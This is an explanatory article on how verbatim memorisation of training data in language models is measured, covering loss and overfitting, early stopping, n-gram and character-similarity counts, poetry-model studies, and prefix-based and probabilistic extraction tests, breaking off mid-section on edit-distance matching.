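# How training-data memorisation is measured in language models, and how overfitting and early stopping change the measured rates

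## What do memorisation, overfitting and early stopping mean?

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict text one small piece at a time. Sometimes its output repeats the training text word for word. Researchers loosely call this memorisation and usually report it as a memorisation rate, meaning the share of tested units (lines of verse, passages, or runs of a few consecutive words) that a model reproduces from its training text under a stated procedure. The rate depends on the procedure. It also depends on how long the model trained, because a model that goes over the same text many times comes to fit that text more closely than it fits the language in general. Overfitting is the stage at which this closer fit starts to make the model less accurate on new text, and early stopping is the usual precaution against it.

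### Predicting the next token

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, after "The dog barked at the", "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*).

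The probability of a longer passage is the product of these next-token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the phrase has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a language model as a collection of next-symbol probabilities, including one for a special symbol that ends the text.

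Loss measures how badly the model predicts a given text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each one. For the three-token phrase, the negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.69, so the loss is 0.34. A token given a probability of 1 adds nothing, and one given a very low probability adds a lot. At every step the model receives the true preceding tokens, whatever it would have written itself, which researchers call teacher forcing. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 1.41. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Perplexity and loss always rise and fall together, so a developer can track either one.

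A decoding rule turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time, apart from small hardware and software effects. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes from only the most probable tokens, so the output varies from run to run.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can greatly change how often a model reproduces a training passage. If a passage has 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9 given the ones before it, greedy decoding reproduces it on every run. Sampling reproduces it with probability 0.9 to the power 50, or about once in 190 attempts. If one of those tokens instead has probability 0.4 and another token at that position has 0.5, greedy decoding always picks the wrong token there and never reproduces the passage, while sampling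 still does so about once in 440 attempts. A test with greedy decoding can therefore overstate how often an ordinary user would see one passage and miss another that the user would sometimes see.

### Training, and when to stop it

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its predictions. Training changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss on a batch of training text. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and any checkpoint can serve as a finished model. They also hold some text out of training. Training loss is the loss on the training text, and validation loss is the loss on the held-out text.

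The figures in this table are invented, but the pattern is common when a model trains repeatedly on a small body of text.

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation perplexity | Epochs since the best validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.35 | 3.62 | 37.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 3.45 | 31.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 3.40 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 3.46 | 31.8 | 1 |
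| 6 | 1.90 | 3.58 | 35.9 | 2 |
| 7 | 1.60 | 3.75 | 42.5 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 3.95 | 51.9 | 4 |

Training loss and validation loss both fall until epoch 4. From epoch 5, training loss keeps falling while validation loss rises, which is overfitting. By epoch 8, the model predicts unseen text barely better than it did after epoch 1.

Early stopping means ending training, or choosing a checkpoint, when a held-out measure stops improving. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) says its purposes are to save computation and limit overfitting, and traces it to work by Prechelt and by Caruana and colleagues. Developers usually use a patience rule, where patience is the number of further epochs they will allow without improvement. With a patience of two, the run in the table ends after epoch 6.

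The rule halts training at epoch 6, but the best checkpoint is from epoch 4, and the developer has to go back and load it. A developer who instead keeps the weights that are in memory when the run halts has a model with two epochs of overfitting. That developer can still truthfully report having used early stopping, so the term alone doesn't identify which checkpoint was kept. Without any rule, the last checkpoint would be from epoch 8. Perplexity on the training text is 13.5 at epoch 4, 6.7 at epoch 6 and 3.9 at epoch 8, so the three models differ considerably in how readily they copy that text.

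Stopping rules usually tolerate some epochs without improvement because validation loss fluctuates, and a rule with no patience may end the run at a chance rise. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, trained small models far past their best point and then checked what a stopping rule would have chosen. A patience of five picked the true minimum in 172 of 174 runs. They counted patience in evaluations, which came about every two-thirds of an epoch on their 7.4-million-token collections, so a patience of five lasted a little over three epochs. Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*, also used a patience of five, but counted it in whole epochs. That setting would never have triggered in the invented run, which ends before five epochs without improvement have passed.

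Real runs can be more lopsided than the table. In *Vectorizing Classical Tamil*, Gopinath and Sivanesan (2026) trained a model to write commentaries on Tamil verses from 1,136 pairs of verse and commentary. In the main stage, training loss fell from 5.78 to 1.86 over 20 epochs. Validation loss fell to its lowest value, 9.42, at epoch 4, then rose to 9.79 by the end, which was worse than after the first epoch. They went back to the epoch-4 checkpoint. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), validation loss in a 100-epoch run was lowest at epoch 16 and rose steadily after that. Without the validation curve, the number of epochs therefore gives little idea of how far a model has overfitted.

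Developers also don't always stop training when the loss reaches its minimum. Many fix the amount of training in advance. Others may train past the minimum deliberately, because continued training can improve a model's performance on practical tasks after its loss has stopped falling, according to earlier evidence cited by Shin and Kim.

### Three senses of memorisation

The word covers three things that people often run together.

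In one sense, memorisation means information held in the model's weights. Lemley and Cooper say a model has memorised a passage in this sense when training has led it to place unusually high probability on that passage, whether or not anyone ever prompts the model. Researchers can't yet read this information directly from the weights in any general way, so they infer it from the text the model produces or the probabilities it assigns.

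Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. The typical test gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it continues the passage correctly. Less text can be extracted than is memorised, sometimes much less. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) examined *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. The paper counted 68.5% of the book as memorised, because the model gave those passages higher probabilities than it gave any new prose in a comparable book published after its training. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 queries. The model is so unlikely to produce much of the remaining memorised text that nobody would see it in practice.

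The last is text that the model copies without being asked to, while answering an ordinary request. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) asked conversational models for text such as tutorials, stories and film reviews. They used web text as a proxy for the training data, which is undisclosed. On average, 8–15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear verbatim on the web. Some of those strings are rare, but others are stock phrases that anyone might write, so the figure does not directly measure what the models have memorised.

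Authors use the same word in different senses. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) use "regurgitation" for any near-exact copy in the output, whatever the user intended. Aerni and colleagues trace the word to earlier work that used it for text researchers had deliberately extracted. In either sense, a memorisation rate counts reproduced text, so it is evidence about the weights but does not measure everything in them.

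### Overfitting is an average, memorisation is not

Overfitting is detected by comparing average loss on the training text with average loss on held-out text, but these averages can hide the memorisation of individual passages. Suppose a training set has 10,000 passages of equal length, each with a loss of about 3, and the model perfectly learns ten that contain telephone numbers, so that their loss drops to zero. Average training loss falls by only 0.003, which is too little to notice on a chart, and validation loss may not change at all.

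A model can also overfit without memorising. At epoch 5 in the invented table, the model is overfitting, but its training loss of 2.25 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.11 per token. A model could reach that average by predicting all its training text somewhat better than new text, without being able to recite any of it.

Papers disagree about how memorisation relates to overfitting. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) describes memorisation as something that occurs when a model overfits. *SoK* (2023), a survey of defences and risks in machine learning, says a model can do both, neither, or either one alone. Its definition of memorisation is for classifiers and depends on whether the output for a training example changes if that example is left out of the training set, so it does not apply directly to copied text. The arithmetic above shows that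 copying and overfitting can also occur separately. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) provides experimental support, reporting that models memorised unusual, random training data long before they reached their best performance.

### Why people measure it, and why one model has several rates

Which sense of memorisation matters depends on the reason for measuring it. In copyright law, it may matter whether the weights themselves contain a copy of the training data. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and describe two recent rulings. A Munich court held that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures it had trained on. For privacy, what somebody could extract matters more. Privacy is a particular worry in fine-tuning, the further training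 of an existing model on a smaller and often private data set, which Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) studied in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*.

Unprompted copying is the concern for originality. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could pass the standard test of machine poetry, whether readers can tell it from human poetry, by producing near-copies of human poems. Memorisation can also spoil benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare models. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* cites Codex, an early code-writing model that could complete problems from the HackerRank website without seeing the full task. When researchers altered the problems slightly, Codex tended to give the solution to the original.

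Memorisation tests differ because they serve many purposes, and the differences in their results can be surprisingly large. Changing only the unit of text tested can greatly change the measured rate, even when the model's weights stay the same. One small GPT-2 model that Chen and colleagues trained on German quatrains had a memorisation rate of 8.70% for single verses, 0.10% for couplets and zero for whole quatrains. Cooper and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. It continued 7.54% of them correctly for the next 10 tokens and 0.74% for the next 50.

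The measured memorisation rate also depends on the checkpoint. Slack and Al Moubayed tested their models after every epoch, for up to eight epochs, and so obtained several rates from one training run. Chen and colleagues used early stopping because they expected overfitting to bias their memorisation rates. A given model therefore has no single memorisation rate unless the unit, the procedure and the checkpoint are specified.

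## How is copying counted in text a model writes on its own?

To count copying, researchers let a model write with an ordinary request or no prompt, then search the training text for matches to its output. They don't pick a target passage beforehand, so a match can come from anywhere in the training text. If the developer keeps that text private, they search a substitute. They also need a rule for what counts as a match, usually based on either identical runs of words or a score for how similar two lines are.

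### Shared runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words. The n-gram overlap of a generated text is the share of its n-grams that also occur in the training text. A text of 20 tokens contains 17 4-grams, because one starts at every token except the last three.

Suppose a model writes 20 tokens that match a training passage except for the tenth. A test that requires all 20 to match finds no copying. But only four of the 17 4-grams include the changed token, so the other 13 still match. The table shows that a smaller share of longer n-grams still match, assuming that those with the changed token occur nowhere else in the training text.

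| n | n-grams in the span | n-grams that still match | n-gram overlap | Tokens inside a matching run of at least n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 13 | 76% | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| 5 | 16 | 11 | 69% | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 60% | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 9% | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 20 (0%) |

The last column counts tokens instead of n-grams. A token counts as copied if it lies inside any matching run that is long enough, so changing one word lowers the count much less than it would with n-grams. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) uses this kind of count, which it calls coverage, to measure how much of a song or book already occurs in a large body of text. It ignores runs of fewer than five words because they often match by coincidence.

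Papers don't always make clear which count they use, and sometimes one name covers both. The Creativity Index, for example, is an originality score that rises as copying falls. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) computes it from the share of words that lie outside every matching run, for minimum lengths from 5 to 12. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one minus the n-gram overlap, averaged over lengths from 5 to 11. Averaged over lengths 5 to 11, the 20-token near-copy above would score 0.25 by the word count and 0.64 by the n-gram count, which makes it look fairly original.

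### Short runs and long runs

The choice of n can decide whether a change in a model shows up at all. Chen, Brahman and colleagues were trying to make models copy less. From a million web documents they took the 16,000 whose openings a model continued most faithfully, and had another model paraphrase those passages. They then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases to the originals. Before and after this training, they asked for stories, poems and speeches and measured the overlap with the Pile, a large public collection of text. These are the results for stories:

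| Model | 5-gram overlap before | 5-gram overlap after | 11-gram overlap before | 11-gram overlap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.0% | 98.4% | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 98.5% | 98.2% | 19.8% | 7.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 97.4% | 97.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% |

The Tulu models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained further to follow instructions, and SFT marks the earlier stage of that training. Results for poems and speeches were similar. Across the three models and three kinds of text, 11-gram overlap fell in all nine cases. The 5-gram figure changed by at most three points and rose in four cases, so someone who saw only the 5-gram figures would conclude that the training had no effect.

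One reason is that the 5-gram score could hardly change. When 99% of a story already matches, much of it presumably by chance, the score can't distinguish a model that copies from one that writes ordinary English. Another possible reason, suspected by Chen, Brahman and colleagues, is that a model trained this way departs from a memorised passage only after writing a long stretch of it. A small departure would be enough to produce their result. In the 20-token example, one changed token removes every 11-gram but leaves 11 of the 16 5-grams. A fall in 11-gram overlap is therefore good evidence of fewer long verbatim runs, but the model may still be following the same passages with an occasional word changed. The choice of n matters just as much when a developer uses an n-gram score to decide when to stop training.

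Changing the rule can also change which model appears to copy most. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of fiction by recent models, compared generated stories with the human stories they were paired with. One rule marked a story as suspect if it shared a run of 13 tokens with its human counterpart. A stricter rule required at least four different shared 8-grams, 8-gram coverage of at least 5%, and a common run of at least 30 tokens. Both rules adjusted for matches that also occur between unrelated human stories. GPT-5.4 had the most suspect stories under the 13-token rule, with 64 against 58 for DeepSeek V3.2. Under the stricter rule, DeepSeek V3.2 had 13 and GPT-5.4 had 7. Neither ranking is secure, because these counts are small compared with the roughly 10,000 stories per model.

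### Earlier work on novelty

Older studies usually reported novelty, the share of generated n-grams that do not occur in the training text, rather than overlap. They plotted it for many values of n instead of choosing one.

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, measured copying in text written by several small models and GPT-2. They counted an n-gram as copied if it appeared in the training data, in the prompt or earlier in the model's own text. In text from three models trained on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia, 2–3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in human text from the same source. For runs of more than six words, the models' text had a larger share of new runs than the human text. In rare cases, though, GPT-2 reproduced a training passage of more than 1,000 words, which would barely change an average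 over n-grams.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They indexed the Pile, 334 billion tokens by their count, so that they could look up runs of any length, and tested the Pythia models, which were trained on it. The results reversed the earlier pattern, with the largest Pythia model writing slightly more new word pairs than people did (8% against 5%) but fewer new 10-grams (93% against 98%). Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and training sets may explain the disagreement. Within the Pythia family, larger models did write less novel text. Many of the long copied runs were software licences and standard lines of code. One 64-token run from a licence occurred about 45,000 times in the Pile, so copying it is little evidence that the model would repeat a passage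 that appeared only once.

Decoding also made a large difference. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before it samples. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and 0 is greedy decoding. For the largest Pythia model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the share of new 10-grams from 93% to 71%. McCoy and colleagues found that every decoding change that made text more novel also lowered its quality, measured by how well another language model could predict the text. A low copying rate can therefore come from a model that writes badly.

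Aerni and colleagues, by contrast, found that temperature hardly affected copying in the conversational models they tested. Those models had received further training that Pythia had not, and the study measured copying differently, so the two results need not conflict. But a finding about decoding from one kind of model may not apply to another.

### Counting characters or whole texts

Aerni and colleagues report overlap as the share of characters in a model's output that belong to strings of at least 50 characters also found in ten terabytes of web text. Many tests that deliberately extract training text use a threshold of 50 tokens, which is 150–200 characters, or three to four times as long.

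They also subtracted from each matching string the longest part it shared with the prompt, because a model asked for an essay about a famous quotation may simply repeat the quotation from the prompt. Their web text ended in March 2022, before some of the models' training data did, and left out private sources, so they treat their figures as a lower bound on how much training data the models reproduced.

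Overlap varied with the kind of writing requested. Requests for encyclopedia entries gave an average overlap above 27%, while half the responses to story prompts from Reddit contained no matching string of 50 characters. Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of responses contained a match of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained a match of 1,000. A single average over a mixture of tasks doesn't show most of this, and it would change if the mixture did.

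Another option is to count the texts that contain copied passages. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports the share of generated texts with at least one 50-token run that matches the training data, excluding runs that just repeat the same phrase. The share was 0.4–0.9% with generic prompts and 1.4–2.8% with prompts closer to the subject matter of the training data. With no prompt, it ranged from 1.9% for one model to 41.4% for OLMo 3, so a model writing freely does not necessarily copy less than one given a task.

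The share of texts that count as copied also depends on how long the texts are. If every 100-token stretch has a 1% chance of containing a long match, about 1% of 100-token texts will count as copied, but almost 10% of 1,000-token texts will. The share of n-grams or characters that are copied does not grow with length in this way.

### Similarity between lines

N-gram counts can miss copying in verse because the lines are so short. If a model generates the line "the moon was on the silent sea" and the training text contains "the moon is on the silent sea", most readers would call the first a copy of the second. But each line has seven words and therefore three 5-grams, all of which include the third word, where the lines differ, so the 5-gram overlap is zero.

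Researchers who study machine-written poetry have instead used Ratcliff-Obershelp similarity, a measure from the 1980s that compares two strings character by character. It is twice the number of matched characters divided by the total length of both strings. Identical strings score 1, and strings with no characters in common score 0. To find the matched characters, the algorithm takes the longest run that the strings share. It then does the same with the text to the left of that run and, separately, with the text to the right, until nothing more matches.

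For the two lines about the moon, counting spaces, it works like this:

- The generated line has 30 characters and the training line has 29, which makes 59 in total.
- The longest shared run is "s on the silent sea", with 19 characters. It begins with the last letter of "was" and "is".
- To the left of it, the lines share "the moon " (9 characters, including the final space). The leftover letters, "wa" and "i", don't match.
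- The matched characters add up to 28, and 2 × 28 / 59 is about 0.95.

With a threshold of 0.9, the generated line counts as copied.

Now suppose the nearest training line is "the moon is on the restless sea", which has 31 characters. The algorithm matches "the moon ", "s on the " and " sea", which gives 22 characters. It also matches "s" and "le" in the unrelated words "silent" and "restless", which brings the total to 25. The similarity is 2 × 25 / 61, or about 0.82, so the line doesn't count as copied. Because ordinary lines share letters in this way, a middling score is weak evidence of copying.

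Python's *difflib*, a standard module for comparing texts, implements a slightly more elaborate version of this measure, and its score can depend on which string comes first. It gives "tide" against "diet" a similarity of 0.25, and "diet" against "tide" 0.5. When a string has 200 characters or more, its default setting also treats very frequent characters as noise, including most common letters in ordinary text. Single verses are too short for this to matter, but some quatrains (stanzas of four lines) are long enough, so a reported score should come with the software and settings used.

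### Copying in 36 poetry models

The fullest use of this measure is the poetry study by Chen and colleagues, who trained 16 German and 20 English models on quatrains by human poets. Four of these, two for each language, were systems designed for poetry, DeepSpeare and Structured Adversary. The others were general-purpose language models that they trained further on the quatrains. One family of these, ByGPT5, processes text one character at a time, and the rest use words or parts of words. They trained each general-purpose model once with labels for rhyme and metre and once without.

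The German training set had 253,843 quatrains and the English one 181,670. An earlier version of the collection contained every run of four consecutive lines from the source poems, so most lines appeared in several quatrains. Chen and colleagues removed these overlaps because repetition in the training text would have affected the variety of the models' output.

They then drew 1,000 quatrains from each model and compared the whole quatrains, couplets (two lines) and single verses with the training set. A quatrain counted as memorised if its similarity to some training quatrain was at least 0.7. The threshold was stricter for couplets (0.8) and single verses (0.9) because shorter texts are more likely to resemble each other even without copying.

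If a model altered every line of a quatrain about as much as "silent" and "restless" alter the line about the moon, the whole quatrain would score roughly 0.82 and count as memorised, even though none of its verses would. The three rates are therefore separate tests, and the quatrain rate is not simply a stricter version of the verse rate.

None of the 36 models produced a memorised quatrain. At a threshold as loose as 0.7, this is good evidence that wholesale copying of stanzas was rare in these models. Couplet rates were zero for 23 models and between 0.05% and 0.15% for the other 13. Verse rates ranged from 0.10% to 8.70%:

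| Model | German | German, with style labels | English | English, with style labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Adversary | 0.40% | – | 0.10% | – |
| DeepSpeare | 0.83% | – | 0.83% | – |
| ByGPT5, smaller | 1.23% | 0.68% | 0.93% | 0.75% |
| ByGPT5, larger | 1.30% | 0.90% | 1.23% | 0.58% |
| GPT2, smaller | 8.70% | 6.90% | 4.03% | 2.03% |
| GPT2, larger | 6.85% | 4.38% | 3.90% | 2.33% |
| GPTNeo, smaller | – | – | 4.73% | 3.50% |
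| GPTNeo, larger | – | – | 5.60% | 3.88% |
| LLaMA2, smaller | 5.45% | 0.70% | 2.48% | 0.55% |
| LLaMA2, larger | 4.65% | 4.03% | 3.45% | 2.23% |
| LLaMA3 | 3.60% | 2.33% | 2.88% | 1.65% |

The couplet rates are too low to rank the models. A sample of 1,000 quatrains contains 2,000 couplets, so a rate of 0.05% is one couplet and the highest rate, 0.15%, is three. All 36 models together produced 22 memorised couplets out of 72,000. A model that produced none in 2,000 could plausibly have a true rate as high as 0.15%. Even the widest gap, three couplets against none, could be due to chance. If two models had the same true rate and produced three memorised couplets between them, all three would come from one model a quarter of the time.

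The paper nevertheless cites couplet rates as evidence that larger models memorise more, based on differences of one or two couplets. Its summary of averages also seems to contain a misprint. It gives a German couplet rate of 4.76% for the word-based models, but their individual results average 0.05%, and 4.76% is the average of their verse rates.

Verse rates are more informative because each sample has 4,000 verses. The smaller German GPT2 model's rate of 8.70% is 348 verses, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, so it is clearly higher than Structured Adversary's 0.40%. But the rates for the two English ByGPT5 models, 0.93% and 1.23%, differ by only 12 verses, which could easily be due to chance.

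In all 16 of the study's comparisons, the model trained with style labels had a lower verse rate than its counterpart without them, by 1.47 percentage points on average. A result this consistent is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The effect of model size is much less clear. The larger model had the higher verse rate in 9 of 14 pairs, but among the German models the smaller ones had slightly higher rates on average. The two largest differences were also in opposite directions. With style labels, the larger German LLaMA2 model copied 3.33 points more than the smaller one, while the larger German GPT2 model copied 2.52 points less.

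These margins cover only chance variation in which poems the researchers sampled. Chen and colleagues trained each model once and acknowledge that this introduced some randomness. Their early GPT2 models, trained with slightly different settings, differed from the final ones in vocabulary and rhyme. The models may also have stopped training at different points, which could account for some of the differences in copying.

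A low rate also doesn't mean that the poems were good. Structured Adversary had the lowest verse rate in both languages, but a human judge who compared quatrains for coherence and meaning ranked its quatrains worst in their group 8 times out of 12 in German and 11 out of 12 in English. The sample was small and the judge was not a native speaker of English, but the result fits the earlier finding that text can be novel because it makes little sense.

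### What the poetry results say about early stopping

Chen and colleagues trained the general-purpose models for up to 50 epochs and stopped early according to the loss or perplexity on held-out quatrains. They did so because "overfitting may negatively bias certain metrics like memorization rates", presumably by raising the rates. But they report no run without early stopping, so we can't tell from the study whether it changed the rates, or by how much. Even with early stopping, the smaller German GPT2 model reproduced about one verse in twelve.

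In an earlier study, *ByGPT5*, Belouadi and Eger (2022) used the same similarity measure and the same threshold of 0.7 for quatrains, and trained their models for ten epochs. They generated 3,600 English and 2,700 German quatrains per model. In English, 3.64% of quatrains from a medium-sized GPT-2 model were copied, compared with 0.39% from a smaller GPT-2 model and none from the three sizes of ByGPT5. In German, the rate was 1.81% for GPT-2 and between zero and 0.81% for ByGPT5. The highest rate, 3.64%, is about 130 quatrains, far too many to be explained by sampling chance.

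The two studies do not show that early stopping caused the fall from 3.64% to zero. Belouadi and Eger used the version of the collection with overlapping quatrains, in which a line from the middle of a poem appears in four quatrains, so their models could be trained on that line 40 times over ten epochs. The later study removed the overlaps and used different model sizes and a different prompt format. Any of these changes could have reduced the copying, and neither study varied one while holding the others fixed.

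## How is copying tested by prompting a model with its training text?

In a more direct test, researchers give the model the opening of a training passage, called the prefix, and check whether it writes what follows, called the suffix. They already know the correct suffix, so they don't have to search the whole training set for a match. Papers usually call this discoverable extraction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes it as the standard measure in research and in the reports companies publish with new models.

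The usual version has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of 100-token passages from the training data.
2. Split each passage into a prefix of 50 tokens and a suffix of 50 tokens.
3. Give the model the prefix and let it write 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
4. Count the passage as extractable if all 50 tokens match the suffix.
5. Divide the number of extractable passages by the number tested.

A model that completes 61 of 10,000 passages has a memorisation rate of 0.61%. A continuation with 49 correct tokens counts as a failure, the same as one with none. A failure doesn't prove that the model has not memorised the passage, because another prompt or decoding rule might have produced it.

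### The original test and its sample

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it by greedy decoding when given k tokens that come directly before it in the training data. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes the number when given "My phone number is".

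In earlier work, researchers had GPT-2 generate text freely and identified only about 600 memorised passages from its 40 gigabytes of training text. Carlini and colleagues wanted a tighter estimate of how much models memorise. Testing every passage in the Pile with their largest model would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so they tested samples instead.

Carlini and colleagues deliberately over-represented repeated text in their main sample by including equal numbers of passages from each level of repetition, up to passages that occur hundreds of times in the Pile. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of these passages when given 50 tokens of context. In a random sample from the Pile, it completed only about 7%, even with 950 tokens of context. The main sample is useful for studying what makes text extractable, but 33% is far too high as an estimate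 of how much of the Pile GPT-J can recite. Carlini and colleagues give a lower bound of 1% for that share.

Later researchers kept the basic test but varied its details. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) uses 32 tokens for the prefix and 32 for the suffix. Other work replaces the yes-or-no result with a probability, accepts small differences from the suffix, or runs the same test on text outside the training data. The terminology has also changed. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) uses "extractable" without a qualifier to mean that someone without the training data could construct a prompt that makes the model produce the memorised text, which is harder than getting it to continue a known passage.

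### What the prefix, the suffix and the decoding rule do

A longer prefix raises the measured rate of copying. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-J 450 tokens of context instead of 50, the share of passages it completed rose from 33% to 65%. A short prefix may fit many documents, and extending it usually narrows them to one. Long prefixes are therefore better for finding out what a model has memorised, but less useful for studying attacks, since an attacker who needs 450 exact tokens to obtain the next 50 already has most of the text.

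Even a long prefix can occur in several training documents with different continuations, so a model may fail the test by copying from the wrong document. For passages repeated about 100 times, 15.8% of GPT-J's outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the training data.

A longer suffix lowers the rate or leaves it unchanged, because a model can't get 50 tokens right without getting the first 10 right. This is one reason that OLMo 2's rate on Wikipedia was about ten times higher for 10 tokens than for 50. A model can also guess a short suffix more easily without having memorised it. Results from a 32-token test and a 50-token test are therefore not comparable. Even two 50-token tests may cover different amounts of text, since models divide text into tokens differently and some kinds of text take more tokens than others. Fifty tokens averaged 25 words in the data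 that Carlini and colleagues used, which includes a lot of code, but cover roughly 37 words of ordinary English.

Carlini and colleagues compared two decoding rules, greedy decoding and beam search, which keeps many partial continuations and looks for the most probable complete sequence. Beam search with 100 beams raised the rate of copying by just under two percentage points on average, and they concluded that the decoding rule made little difference. But they left out random sampling because it favours novel text, even though most users get sampled text and can ask more than once.

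### Measuring the probability of a suffix

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the single greedy attempt with the probability that the model generates the suffix. They feed the model the prefix and the true suffix together (teacher forcing) and record the probability it gives each suffix token. Multiplying these probabilities gives p, the probability of generating the whole suffix in one attempt. This takes a single pass through the model and generates no text.

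If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This assumes that the attempts are independent and use the same prefix and sampling settings. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with it.

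If a model generates a suffix with probability p = 0.01 on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once after 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. After 500 attempts, it is 99.3%. The table also includes a less probable suffix and a more probable one.

| Probability per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
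| 0.162 | 82.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a model has a probability of 0.01 of producing a whole suffix when sampled, a greedy test still records zero if any token in the suffix isn't the most likely next token. Every greedy run would produce the same wrong continuation, but a user who sampled 500 times would almost certainly see the passage at least once.

The last row of the table is a real case from Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens of a suffix but missed the next one, which the model ranked second. With that token in place, every later one would have ranked first. Sampling produced the complete suffix with probability 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

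Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the passages with greedy decoding. With unlimited attempts, sampling only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, it could reproduce at most 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The maximum rates overstate how much copying is likely in practice, because they can include passages that the model has only a tiny chance of producing in any one attempt.

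Greedy decoding can also overstate what users would see. For Pythia 2.8B, it extracted about 1.3% of the passages. Sampling matched that rate after about 17 attempts per passage if a passage counted once it had an even chance of appearing at least once, and after about 169 if it needed a 99.9% chance. Under either condition, about 1.3% of the passages had at least a 4% chance of appearing in a single attempt. Someone who tried each prefix only once or twice could therefore extract far less than the greedy rate implies.

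The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. On these emails, Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had a higher probabilistic rate at every number of attempts when both models had to meet the same required chance of success.

Repeated attempts raise the measured copying rate more for some models and texts than for others. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* reports results from ten continuations of each prefix. A model called Comma reproduced the true next 50 tokens in 2.15% of single attempts, and at least once in ten attempts for 3.1% of prefixes. It reproduced most of these passages in most attempts. For another model, DFM, the rate on one of its training collections rose more steeply, from 1.04% to 2.5%.

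A probability also shows changes that a count of exact matches would miss. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.1 between two checkpoints, greedy decoding may still fail to reproduce the training text at both.

### Copies with a few changes

Requiring an exact match can miss obvious copies. The simplest fix is to keep greedy decoding but accept any continuation within a set edit distance of the suffix. Edit distance is the fewest token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. A tolerance of 10% on a 50-token suffix allows five edits.

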